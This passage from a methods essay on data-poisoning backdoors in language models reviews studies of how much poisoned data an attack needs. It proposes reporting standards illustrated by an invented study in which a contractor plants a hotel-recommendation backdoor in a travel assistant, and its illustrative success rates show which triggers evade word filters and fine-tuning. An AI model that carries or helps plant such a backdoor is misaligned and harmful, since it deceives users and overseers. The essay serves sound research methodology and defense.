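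Their larger runs do not show whether the count is constant. With 50,000 documents containing the rare string, the final ASR was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and in their main experiments the largest model's ASR for this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% between runs. The file paths don't test the frequency argument either, because they are probably rare in web text, even though they may be ordinary on the victim's computer.

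None of these studies varied both the amount of training text and how often a language model's trigger occurs in clean text. Souly and colleagues' smallest model would be large enough for such a test. Researchers could train it on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, using several trigger phrases of known frequency, and measure how many poisoned documents each phrase needs at each training-set size. Until someone does this, a reviewer should read the 2025 result as showing that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant when the trigger is a rare string.

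### A reporting list for a new study

The two cases suggest what a new study should report. The table gives each item for an invented study of the travel assistant, in which researchers fine-tune a model on 50,000 clean records and try to make it recommend Halden hotels.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A contractor adds training records, and ordinary customers supply the trigger unknowingly |
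| Exact triggers | Five rare strings, five phrases and five topics, with the full list and example prompts in an appendix |
| Frequency in clean data | A count for each trigger in all 50,000 records, with none removed |
| Amount of poison | 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 records, with three training runs for each trigger and amount (225 runs) |
| Controls | Three clean models on the same prompts, and neutral text in the trigger's place in the poisoned models |
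| Near-misses | 200 prompts for each trigger that resemble it |
| Defenses | A word filter and clean fine-tuning, with the same settings for every trigger |

Some published studies already do parts of this well. *The Model Plants the Trigger* measured how often each candidate word appeared in three sets of conversations before choosing "dormant". Those counts show how often users might set off the backdoor, but a study also needs to count the trigger in its own training data. De Muri and colleagues removed clean records that contained the trigger, and a study should say whether it did the same, because those records would otherwise compete with the poisoned ones.

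Testing several types of trigger is less informative if the attack is too strong. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* compared four types, including a topic and invisible characters, with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack success rate was 99.20% for the topic and 86.40% for the invisible characters. Because the paper tested only one trigger of each type, at a single poisoning rate, it can't show which type needs less poison.

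The invented study could report its results like this, with ranges over the five triggers of each type where they matter most:

| Result | Rare strings | Phrases | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean records containing the trigger | 0 | 40 to 310 | 150 to 900 |
| Poisoned records needed for an ASR of 50% (median and range) | 30 (20 to 45) | 90 (35 to 260) | 210 (120 to 380) |
| ASR with 400 poisoned records | 97% | 91% | 68% |
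| Clean models on the same prompts | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Neutral text in the trigger's place | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| FTR on ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Rate on near-misses | 4% | 22% | 31% |
| Success on unseen members of the topic | Does not apply | Does not apply | 61% |
| ASR after the word filter | 8% | 88% | 68% |
| ASR after clean fine-tuning | 95% | 70% | 25% |

The researchers could claim that a contractor with 400 records can plant a backdoor triggered by topics customers raise themselves, and that this word filter does not stop it. They could not claim that topic triggers are always harder to plant than phrase triggers, because the ranges for phrases (35 to 260) and topics (120 to 380) overlap.

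In an abstract, the claim "our filter cuts attack success from 97% to 8%" would be accurate only for the rare strings, which no customer in this threat model would type. "Clean fine-tuning leaves backdoors intact" would also be too broad, since fine-tuning cut attack success for topics from 68% to 25%. The abstract should give the filter's result as "from 97% to 8% for five rare strings, from 91% to 88% for five phrases, and no change for five topics".
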